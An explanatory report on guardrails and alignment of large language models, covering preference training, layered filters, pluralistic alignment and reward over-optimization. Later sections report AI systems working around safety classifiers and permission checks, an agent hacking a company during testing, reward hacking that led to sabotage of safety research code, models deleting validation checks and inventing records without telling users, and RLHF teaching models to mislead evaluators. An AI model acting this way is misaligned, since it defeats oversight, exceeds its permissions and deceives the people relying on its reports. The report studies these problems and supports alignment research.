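# Guardrails for Large Language Models: Keeping Them Aligned with Human Values and with Particular Societies

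## Language models, alignment and guardrails

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic. They take in text and write text in reply. A guardrail is any part of a language model system that keeps its behaviour within chosen limits. Some guardrails are trained into the model. Others are outside it: standing instructions, filters that check requests and answers, records that staff review afterwards, and the law. A few companies build the most widely used models, and people all over the world use them, so a limit that suits one company's staff and customers may suit another society badly or miss something that society cares about.

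### How developers make a language model

The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. As Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*, the model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The training program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that actually came next, and slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct token is already in it.

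Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model treats an instruction as more text to continue. Given the line "Write to the landlord about the boiler", it may well add more items, as if the line came from a to-do list. It also reproduces falsehoods and abuse from its training text.

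To turn a base model into an assistant, developers train it further on example answers. Other developers followed the approach OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors, known as labelers, to write the kind of answer it wanted, and assembled about 13,000 prompts (the text a model receives) for this stage. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on a small set of good answers. Developers today often use millions of examples, some written by people and some by other models.

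Example answers show a model what a good reply looks like, but they are slow to write and don't show which of two passable replies is better. So Ouyang and colleagues also had the labelers rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into pairs with one answer marked as better, and these pairs are called preference data. OpenAI then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeler would prefer and to express the prediction as a score. Finally, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model was needed because the labelers could not have read so many answers themselves. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

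Alignment training took far less computation than pretraining. For the largest 2022 models, Türkoğlu reports 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a measure of total arithmetic) for pretraining, 4.9 for training on the example answers and 60 for reinforcement learning. The two later stages together used less than 2 percent as much computation as pretraining, though these figures leave out the labelers' pay. This is one reason groups that could never afford to pretrain a large model can still retrain an existing one for a neglected language or a particular field.

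Developers have since varied this training. An AI model, rather than a person, often compares the answers, and some methods train the model directly on the compared pairs, without a reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes preference training as giving the model "taste". It adds that developers often skip this step where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or much agent work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Companies also go through the stages more than once, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep revising the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies behind them. Many teams also train towards a charter, a written set of principles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes training towards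 the values in the company's charter, which Anthropic calls a constitution, and mentions crowd workers who select preferred answers.

Training on preference data can give a model behaviours that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked how often OLMo 3, an openly published model, sycophantically agreed with its user at each stage of training. The rate more than doubled after the preference stage and stayed high through the next one. People's fondness for being agreed with does not easily explain the increase, since nearly all of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs came from a rule of thumb or another model's judgements.

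### Alignment and capability

A model's capability is what it can do at its best, and its alignment is the degree to which it does what the people it answers to intend and value, including in situations nobody tested. Pretraining supplies most of the knowledge behind its capability, and much of the later training aims to align it.

GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, was capable but poorly aligned. It had 175 billion parameters and a wide range of skills, but it had learned to continue web pages rather than to help the person typing. Ouyang and colleagues compared its answers with those of InstructGPT, a model they had trained on human feedback. Labelers preferred InstructGPT even in a version with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. GPT-3 did already have the ability to give better answers. When the 175-billion-parameter model received the same further training,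 labelers preferred its answers to the original's 85 percent of the time.

Labelers' approval is a rough measure of alignment. InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks that required sticking to a supplied text (21 percent against 41), but it did no better on two tests of social bias and somewhat worse on public language tests, including translation. When a stronger model doesn't do what people intend, it can do more damage than giving a useless answer. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* cites OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

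A model also has to be aligned with somebody's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and they did not claim to have aligned it with "human values". Labelers who had contributed no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so the result did not depend on a few individuals' tastes. But the labelers mostly spoke English, and almost all of the data was in English, so the experiment could not show whether people in Jakarta or Lagos would have ranked the answers the same way.

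### What counts as a guardrail

In the narrow sense, a guardrail is a filter placed around a finished model. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an algorithm that takes in a model's inputs, its outputs or both, and determines whether and how to act to reduce risk. The tools of 2023 and early 2024 fitted that definition well, and the paper reviews three of them. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model retrained to sort requests and answers into categories that its operator writes. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails matches each request against stored examples and then follows a script for that type of conversation. Guardrails AI checks an answer against a specification of its form and content, and has the model try again if the answer fails. Dong and colleagues thought all three offered basic infrastructure but little guidance on building a satisfactory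 guardrail. They thought much of the difficulty lay in deciding what to require, and noted that regulations differ between countries.

In the broad sense, a guardrail is anything that limits a model's behaviour. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, count training as a guardrail, along with prompts and constraints on the wording a model can produce, external filters, toolkits that combine several checks, and limits on what an agent may do. Usage has not settled, and *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) still reserves "guardrails" for the layers added around a model and calls the training "alignment". It argues that a deployed system needs both, because a trained model can still fail when a user finds a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past the model's limits.

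From here on, this report uses "guardrail" in the broad sense, extended slightly to include charters and legal rules. The narrow sense would leave out too much. If a government wants a chatbot to avoid a subject, the company can comply by retraining the model, adding a line to its standing instructions or installing a filter. Anyone who inspects only the filters will miss the other two methods.

The meaning of "guardrail" has broadened, largely because of agents. Once a model could run code or write to a database, checking its text was no longer enough. NeMo Guardrails now supports checks on inputs, dialogue, retrieved documents, actions and outputs, according to *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), which argues that companies need a further layer between the action a model proposes and the system that would carry it out. By November 2026, guardrails included banned phrases, classifiers,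 a second model acting as judge, and monitors that inspect each action and can stop the run, as listed by Amer, Kinczel and Long in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026). All of them let through some forbidden material and block some harmless material.

Guardrails can now even distinguish one product from another. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a single model under two names. Fable, for the general public, had filters on subjects such as cybersecurity. Mythos, with some of those filters lifted, went at first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

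### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a biology teacher asks a tutoring app how an influenza virus gets into a cell. The deploying company, which runs the app, pays a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI for access to a model the developer trained.

Before the question reaches the model, the app puts a system prompt in front of it, a set of standing instructions that the teacher normally never sees. These might say that the readers are fifteen years old, that answers should be in Portuguese, and that the tutor should keep to the syllabus. The deploying company writes this text and can change it in minutes. The teacher may be able to add personal preferences. Both work within bounds set by the developer. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how OpenAI's charter, the Model Spec, separates hard rules from defaults that deploying companies and users can override.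 For example, the model should generally give comic abuse to a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse, but it should not help a user who asks for help with a bomb. OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026. The commentator thezvi compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

Anthropic reports that, on its own site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1, the September model, handled harmful requests. But a system prompt is still a request to the model, and Ramnauth and colleagues stress that it cannot guarantee compliance.

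Next, the question goes through an input filter, a separate classifier that passes or blocks it. The filter would normally pass this question but might block a follow-up about making the virus spread more easily. In the current version, Fable 5.2, the filters block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research tasks, and an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The developer, Anthropic, controls these filters. The deploying company can add stricter ones, but to have Anthropic's loosened it must apply for Mythos and pass vetting. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, whoever runs it chooses the filters or uses none.

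A state can also intervene at this layer. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to both models stopped on June 12, 2026, three days after launch, following a US export-control directive. Poireault, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026), reported that they returned on July 1. Fable had a new classifier that, in over 99 percent of cases, blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted the controls.

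Then the model writes its answer, which is shaped by its training. Only someone who can retrain the model can change this layer, which for Claude or ChatGPT means the developer. Training decisions often involve choices about values. In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should supply the plan, and OpenAI marks an answer that opens with ethical questions as a violation, though a health ministry might prefer that answer. The labelers whose rankings shape the model have limited say because, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, the clients and managers above them often decide which values take priority.

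An output filter can check the answer before the teacher sees it, since a question that looks harmless sometimes produces a harmful answer. Control over this filter is divided much as it is for the input filter. If the app also let the model act, say by sending worksheets to parents, another check would limit which tools and files the model could use. The deploying company would set most of those permissions because it owns the systems. Each check adds some delay.

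The exchange may also be logged. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic made 30-day retention mandatory for all Fable traffic. The consultancy's analysis warns customers that safety monitoring could now be visible to government. Reviewing logs can reveal behaviour that the earlier layers missed. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. Developers also adjust filters that block too much. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic maintains that the protection is as strong as before. States influence this last layer through reporting and risk-assessment duties, such as those in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

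The teacher can reword the question, change a few preferences or switch to another app. Ziems and colleagues find that most users have little more control than this over the design of these systems. The pupils have even less, since they will hear the explanation the next morning without having opened the app.

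## What staying aligned with a society means

An aligned model acts in line with the intentions and values of the people it answers to. But people can intend one thing and value another, and either can differ from what would be good for them. Members of a society also disagree with one another. So calling a model aligned means little without specifying whose intentions, values or interests it is aligned with.

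### Six possible targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things an AI system could be aligned with. It could follow a person's instructions literally, or do what the person intends by them. It could act on revealed preferences, which the person's behaviour suggests, or on informed preferences, which the person would have if rational and well informed. It could serve the person's interests, meaning what is objectively best for them. Or it could follow values, and do what it morally ought to do "as defined by the individual or society".

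One request can show how all six differ. Suppose a woman who works in a distant city asks an assistant to write a resignation letter, effective today, so that she can move home and look after her father, who has had a stroke. A model that followed the instruction literally would write the letter even if her contract required three months' notice. Gabriel compares this literalism to the story of King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for and not what he wanted. A model that followed her intention, which is to leave on good terms, would ask about the notice period.

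If she has drafted this letter four times in a year and never sent it, a model that inferred her preferences from her behaviour might conclude instead that she would rather stay. She might equally be dreading the conversation with her manager. Gabriel points out that many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and that even a correct inference can be a poor guide. People want things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and those who have had little learn to want less. A daughter who has always heard that care is women's work may not think of asking her brother to help.

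Perhaps her employer offers a year of carer's leave and she doesn't know about it. Her informed preference would then be for a letter asking for leave instead. Aligning a model with informed preferences corrects mistakes of fact and reasoning, but a well-informed person can still want to harm someone, so Gabriel thinks the model would need further limits.

Her interests include her health, her income and her bond with her father, and these may conflict. Gabriel argues that most people accept that some core things make a life go well, such as health, security and social ties. Yet an action such as theft can serve someone's interests and still be wrong. Choosing interests as the target also leaves open whose interests count.

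Finally, she may believe that she owes her father this, whatever the consequences for her. A model guided by her values would help her go. Gabriel prefers values as a target because principles can combine the other five targets. For example, the model can follow the woman's directions within limits that protect her father and brother. This leaves open which principles to use and who chooses them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) adds that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to work with, and proposes defining them as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are merely means to something else. Under that definition, a researcher could ask the woman what decided the matter. "Being there when he needs me" would count as a value, and "saving on care fees" probably would not.

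### Three meanings of "a society's values"

Gabriel's last target mentions society, and "a society's values" can mean what most of its people say they value, what its laws and constitution require, or what serves its interests. Suppose 70 percent of adults in a country say in a survey that children should look after ageing parents at home. The law requires adult children only to contribute money, and the constitution promises women equal treatment at work. As the population ages, the country also needs more people in paid jobs, and many frail parents would do better with trained carers. A woman asks an AI assistant whether she should leave her job to care for her parent. An assistant fitted to the survey would encourage her to resign. One fitted to the law would tell her what she must pay and leave the rest to her. One designed to serve the country's interests might first suggest a local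 day-care centre for her parent.

What people say about their values in surveys doesn't reliably predict what they think in a particular case. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people from communities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard value questionnaires and also ranked their priorities in concrete situations, including family ones. Their questionnaire answers only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. People with different values also reached similar answers. Two people may both say that a daughter should move home to care for a parent, one out of duty and the other from distrust of care homes, but they would disagree if a good care home opened nearby.

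The law has the advantage of being public, written down and made through some recognised procedure. But it doesn't cover most of what people ask an assistant, and it can be unjust or conflict with common practice. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, give the example of places where bribery is an ordinary way to get things done. A model fitted to local preferences there would help users arrange bribes, which is illegal and harms the society. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat lawfulness as a limit on what a model may help with, not as the source of its aims. Even this is difficult with some laws, because a model can't honestly obey a rule that requires it to assert a falsehood. If the rule only requires it to leave something out, it can comply and disclose the omission.

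A society's interests are the hardest of the three to establish, because somebody has to judge what they are rather than look them up in a survey or statute book. That judgement can be morally wrong as well as factually wrong. In Gabriel's example, punishing an innocent person to prevent a riot might serve a society's collective interest but would still be wrong. Anyone who claims to know a people's interests better than they do can also use that claim to justify overruling them. A developer that advertises a model as aligned with a country's values should at least say which meaning it intends, because a survey, a legal review and a study of outcomes would test for different things.

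### People outside the conversation

Suppose a woman asks a language model for a message that will persuade her father to sign over his house before he has taken advice. The message works, and she gives the answer a high rating. If the exchange went into preference data, it would count as a success, because she gained from it and her father, who was not in the chat, did not rate it.

Ziems and colleagues call people in the father's position indirect stakeholders. In their example, a doctor uses a model to write up clinical notes. The patient never uses the system but is affected by its mistakes, and the family and the insurer may be too. Indirect harm can also reach a whole society. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites online services that pursued engagement and helped spread misinformation, which harmed people well beyond those who clicked on it.

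Polling more users can still leave out other people a model affects. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, imagine a poll on whether people would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, and the result accurately records what they would enjoy, but it leaves out the writers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, however large the majority against them.

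A company can also be satisfied with a model that harms outsiders. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) tests agents in regulated industries whose standing instructions, such as keeping a matter confidential, conflict with public welfare. It treats such cases as having no single correct answer, since the company may want the agent to comply and a regulator may want it to report. Neither user ratings nor the company's satisfaction would settle the matter, so somebody has to ask the people the system affects or follow what happens to them. Nobody can consult every indirect stakeholder, so Ziems and colleagues advise designers to identify the most consequential ones early and involve them from then on.

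### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

A developer that has settled on what people value and asked everyone concerned will still find that they disagree. (The section on finding out what a society values covers how to combine conflicting views fairly.) Ordinary preference training treats disagreement as noise around an average, while pluralistic alignment tries to preserve the differences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three forms of pluralistic alignment. The woman's underlying question, whether she should move home to care for her father, shows how they differ.

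**Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Here the model would set out the case for moving home, for bringing her father to live with her, and for paying carers and visiting often. It is hard to decide which views to include. Including views with almost no support creates a false balance, though the model could reduce this by indicating how much support each view has.

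**Steerable pluralism** means faithfully adopting a view that someone specifies. If the woman asks for advice from the standpoint that duty to parents comes first, the model should reason from that standpoint, and would probably discuss how to move rather than whether to. Someone still has to decide which standpoints to allow. A broad label such as "Korean" or "Catholic" may also lead the model to produce a stereotype rather than the views such people hold.

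**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer about as often as a particular population does. In symbols, P_M(y | x) ≈ P_H(y | x), where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x and P_H is the share of people who give that answer. Suppose 50 percent of a country's adults would say that the woman should move home, 30 percent that her father should come to her, and 20 percent that she should pay for care. In a thousand separate conversations, the model should give those answers about 500, 300 and 200 times. That would suit a ministry that wants to try out a survey before paying for it. But the woman asks only once, so chance would decide which answer she gets. The model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as the population holds them.

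*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows, with arithmetic that fits this case, that a good match for the whole country can conceal large errors. Suppose half the adults are over fifty, and 80 percent of them say she should move home, compared with 20 percent of the younger half. Overall, 50 percent say so. A model that reversed the two groups' figures would also give 50 percent, matching the country perfectly while being wrong by 60 percentage points about each half. Anyone who reports a match therefore has to say whose opinions the model matched.

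Sorensen and colleagues note that one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions at once. Under Overton pluralism, every answer includes the view held by 20 percent of people, while under distributional pluralism, one answer in five gives only that view. For advice, Overton pluralism seems the better starting point, with the model steered toward the woman's own view once she has stated it.

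Research has not followed that order of priority. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers, up to October 2026, that tied one of the three forms to the measured views of real people. Only four dealt with presenting a range of views, and none of the four did so for particular countries or subgroups. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does train a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system had to merge the output of several community-specific models.

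More researchers have worked on matching a model's answers to a population's. In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested were further from the spread of human answers after alignment training than before it. Training can also bring a model closer to the public. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model on American opinion surveys. The model's average distance from the public's answers, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen. How well this carried over to other topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topics. As a side effect, a version trained on answers from a television quiz lost much of its ability to write creatively.

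A model that can present the right set of views still falls short if it drops them under pressure. If the woman writes that any decent daughter would go, a model that simply agrees hides the disagreement from her. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism is a requirement on how the conversation goes, not on how many views the outputs cover. The model should keep the conflict of values visible, and if it revises its answer, the user should be able to tell whether it had a reason or just gave in to pressure.

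### When the model, its situations and the society change

A model that passes every test today can become misaligned without anyone intending it, for example when a new version replaces it. Anthropic's Fable went through three versions between June and November 2026, and a test of one version is weak evidence about the next. Someone has to repeat the tests on each version, including tests of how it treats people outside the conversation.

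The situations an assistant faces also change. Suppose the assistant now runs the father's household, ordering his medicines and booking carers, and one night he refuses an ambulance. Probably no survey covered that. Gabriel notes that behaviour reveals preferences only for choices people face, so it provides the least information about rare emergencies. A system that works very fast may also have to act before anyone can direct it.

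Learning the right reasons helps a model in new situations, but correct answers in familiar cases don't prove that it has learned them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models reach decisions on behalf of organisations. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's way of deciding were about equally accurate in their final decisions. A check on outputs alone could not have told these models apart, and they might well have made different decisions in new kinds of cases.

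Changes in the society itself are the hardest to handle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that people's preferences change when they learn facts, reflect, adapt to what is available, or deliberately take up a new way of life. If someone has only learned more, a model can follow the better-informed preference. In other cases, the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one and may result from oppressive or addictive surroundings.

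The same distinction applies to a country. Suppose the share of adults who think children should care for parents at home falls from 70 percent to 40 percent over twenty years. If this happened because good public care became available and people liked it, the model should be updated to reflect the change. But if it happened partly because millions of people took advice from assistants that favoured paid care, the updated model would be following an opinion that assistants had helped to create. A model that is never updated would keep applying the previous generation's opinions. Whoever maintains the model therefore needs current evidence of what people value and some explanation of why it changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence is not obvious.

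### Agreed standards or managed disagreement

These difficulties have led some researchers to stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, differently in different contexts, so there is no fixed set for a model to match. Preferences are still useful as evidence of the standards people apply. When OpenAI's labelers ranked answers for InstructGPT, for instance, they mostly judged whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than whether it was what they wanted for themselves. On this view, preference training already teaches a model a rough standard for how an assistant should behave.

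Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make such standards the explicit target. Each system should meet the standards that fit its role, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should not assume it knows what its user wants, should admit that some options are hard to compare, should respect the user's values as they develop, and should avoid harming others. In the woman's case, it would tell her about carer's leave, lay out the choice without making it for her, and decline to trick her father out of his house. This approach accounts for the father's interests much better than user ratings do.

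People may not agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that groups can use separate systems where outsiders are barely affected, and that a few minimum standards are easier to agree on than a complete ranking of outcomes. Where actual negotiation is impractical, a model could follow what the parties would have agreed to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops this idea, proposing ways to approximate such an agreement with fewer resources when time or computation is short. But there is no actual agreement to check the result against, so whoever works out what the parties would have agreed to gains a good deal of power.

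Kazeev and Phan make a different objection, that a negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. If everyone negotiating thinks daughters should give up their jobs and sons should not, the standard will reflect that view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this by seeking standards that nobody affected, including the daughters, could reasonably reject. But that answer relies on a principle of fairness that the negotiation did not produce. Kazeev and Phan would instead set competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as minimum requirements in advance, and allow local variation beyond them.

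Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, go further and doubt that there are shared values to find. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and goodwill would end up with the same ethics. They observe that many deep disagreements survive education and debate, and that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together anyway. So instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they ask "How can we live together?" and judge a model by whether its behaviour is appropriate to its setting.

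Their design would give systems rich information about their context, let communities customise them, have them keep adapting to feedback, and spread authority among users, companies and regulators. A religious charity's assistant might then start from a daughter's duty, while a trade union's might start from her right to keep her job. If her brother used one and she used the other, the family would need a way to settle the matter that both could accept.

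Leibo and colleagues' approach describes a divided society more realistically than a search for common values does, and it explains why limits need to be local and open to revision. It is weaker on arrangements that are peaceful but unjust. Leibo and colleagues accept that stability can come from coercion or habit as well as from agreement. If daughters give up their jobs because they have no alternative, there may be no conflict to manage. Leibo and colleagues reject the charge of relativism, arguing that methods for living together can be studied rigorously, but a method can work smoothly and still serve some people badly. Gabriel argues that wide support within a society does not make an oppressive practice acceptable, so he looks for principles with support across societies, such as human rights. Leibo and colleagues do let the base model's provider keep some fundamental safety guardrails,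 but they also say that even minimal principles carry the assumptions of the culture in which they were written.

Powerful systems might learn to manipulate the feedback they receive. Leibo and colleagues raise this problem and call for decentralised mechanisms that grow stronger under attack. That is a reasonable goal, but they don't show how to build such mechanisms.

They accept that better information can resolve some disputes, but they also doubt that communities will converge on facts, because communities have different standards of evidence. Kazeev and Phan's insistence on accuracy is the safer guide here. A model can adapt its language, examples and first suggestion to the family it is advising, but whether the father can swallow safely after his stroke does not depend on his community's beliefs.

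## Why alignment gets harder as models become more capable

After choosing whose values a model should follow, a developer still has to get the model to follow them, and has to do so again with each more capable version. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) judged most language models of the time pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Researchers have proposed several reasons for that worry, some with much better evidence than others.

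### Training exploits flaws in the score

A reward model only approximates the judgement of the people whose rankings it learned from. Suppose labelers preferred courteous answers because, in the pairs they saw, the courteous answer was usually also the more careful one. The reward model may then give a lot of weight to courtesy and very little to care. Early in training, the language model's answers become both more courteous and more careful. Later, adding courtesy becomes the easiest way to raise the score, and the answers get worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

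Gao and colleagues measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized a language model against one of these, and tracked how the large model's scores changed. They optimized both by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the smaller reward model scores highest, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

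They also needed to know how far optimization had moved the model from where it began, and for that they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the optimized model gives, take the logarithm of its probability under the optimized model divided by its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Writing d for its square root, and R for true quality relative to the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fitted their results:

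R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α reflects how fast true quality improves at first, and β reflects how fast the reward model's flaws reduce that improvement. Their values depend on the reward model and the method.

On the first curve, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the answers at d = 2 are 1.6 points better than at the start. The gain in true quality peaks at 2.5 points at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. At d = 12, the answers are 2.4 points worse than at the start. On this curve, the gain always returns to zero at twice the distance of the peak. On the reinforcement learning curve, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, so the decline is more gradual.

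These constants make the arithmetic easy, but sampling alone would never get that far. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives d ≈ 2.4, and reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers. A poor reward model has a larger β, which puts the peak at a much smaller d. Reinforcement learning can also reach a large d without generating so many answers to each prompt.

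A common precaution is to subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalized model earned a higher score from the reward model at a given distance, but its true quality at that distance did not measurably improve. Stopping training early gives much the same protection, if the developer knows when to stop. When real people are the judges, the developer can't track true quality directly and has to keep paying them to judge new answers.

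The evidence above does not show that over-optimization gets worse with capability. Gao and colleagues compared language models of two sizes and found that the larger one, which started from a better position, gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more. Optimizing against larger reward models also led to less over-optimization. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan and colleagues trained agents of varying capability in simulations, with rewards that left out something the designers wanted. Here, more capable agents often earned a higher reward while doing worse by the designers' real standard, and in some cases the shift was abrupt. One traffic simulation rewarded average speed when the real aim was short journeys. Larger networks learned to stop cars from joining the motorway, which kept traffic on it moving fast while the blocked cars waited on the ramp.

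The two results are compatible because Pan and colleagues used rewards with a definite gap that took some skill to find, while Gao and colleagues' reward models had many small errors that even a modestly capable model could drift into. Both sets of experiments are now old, and neither used models that could plan and carry out a day's work.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that over-optimization also occurs in methods that use no reward model. The curve that describes it in reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, so capability helps in this respect. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

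*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, true quality grows roughly as √min{log M, K}. In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the judgements, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. While K is smaller than log M, further optimization improves true quality. Beyond that point only more data helps, and slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M but raises the achievable quality by only about 41 percent. A small country that can afford 10,000 careful comparisons is therefore at less of a disadvantage than it might seem. But the law assumes that the comparisons come from the right population, and even 100 million comparisons from the wrong one would not correct for that.

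When a program checks a model's work, as in coding, the model can raise its score by cheating on the check, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic researchers studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat coding tests, then on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to passing coding checks. When asked to help with the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases. Training on human feedback in ordinary chats made it behave well there, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

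The researchers also found that telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, although the model went on cheating. This is probably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that does wrong. The study did not compare weaker and stronger models. The researchers had given the model the knowledge of how to cheat, but a more capable model might well work it out unaided.

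Current models take similar shortcuts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits in which models removed validation checks that were blocking their progress and invented replacement records without telling the user. Developers often can't tell what in training produced such habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If it works at scale, developers could fix the cause of a bad habit instead of training against its symptoms.

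### People can no longer check the work

The people who rank a model's answers have to be able to tell which is better. That is hard when the answers are long programs, legal analyses or summaries of documents that nobody has time to read.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers about a long text, or the computer programs it wrote, were correct. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks but was better at convincing people. They accepted 65 percent of its wrong answers about the texts, up from 41 percent, and 48 percent of its faulty programs, up from 30 percent. This is another example of over-optimization, with hurried people in place of the reward model. More time would have helped them, but the amount of work models produce is growing much faster than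 the time people have to check it.

A weak supervisor can still be useful if the stronger model already has the relevant knowledge and only needs to be shown which task to do. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, including its mistakes. With an adjustment that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was far better than the GPT-2-level model but below GPT-4's own best. The method worked much less well for predicting which of two assistant answers people would prefer, which is the task closest to alignment.

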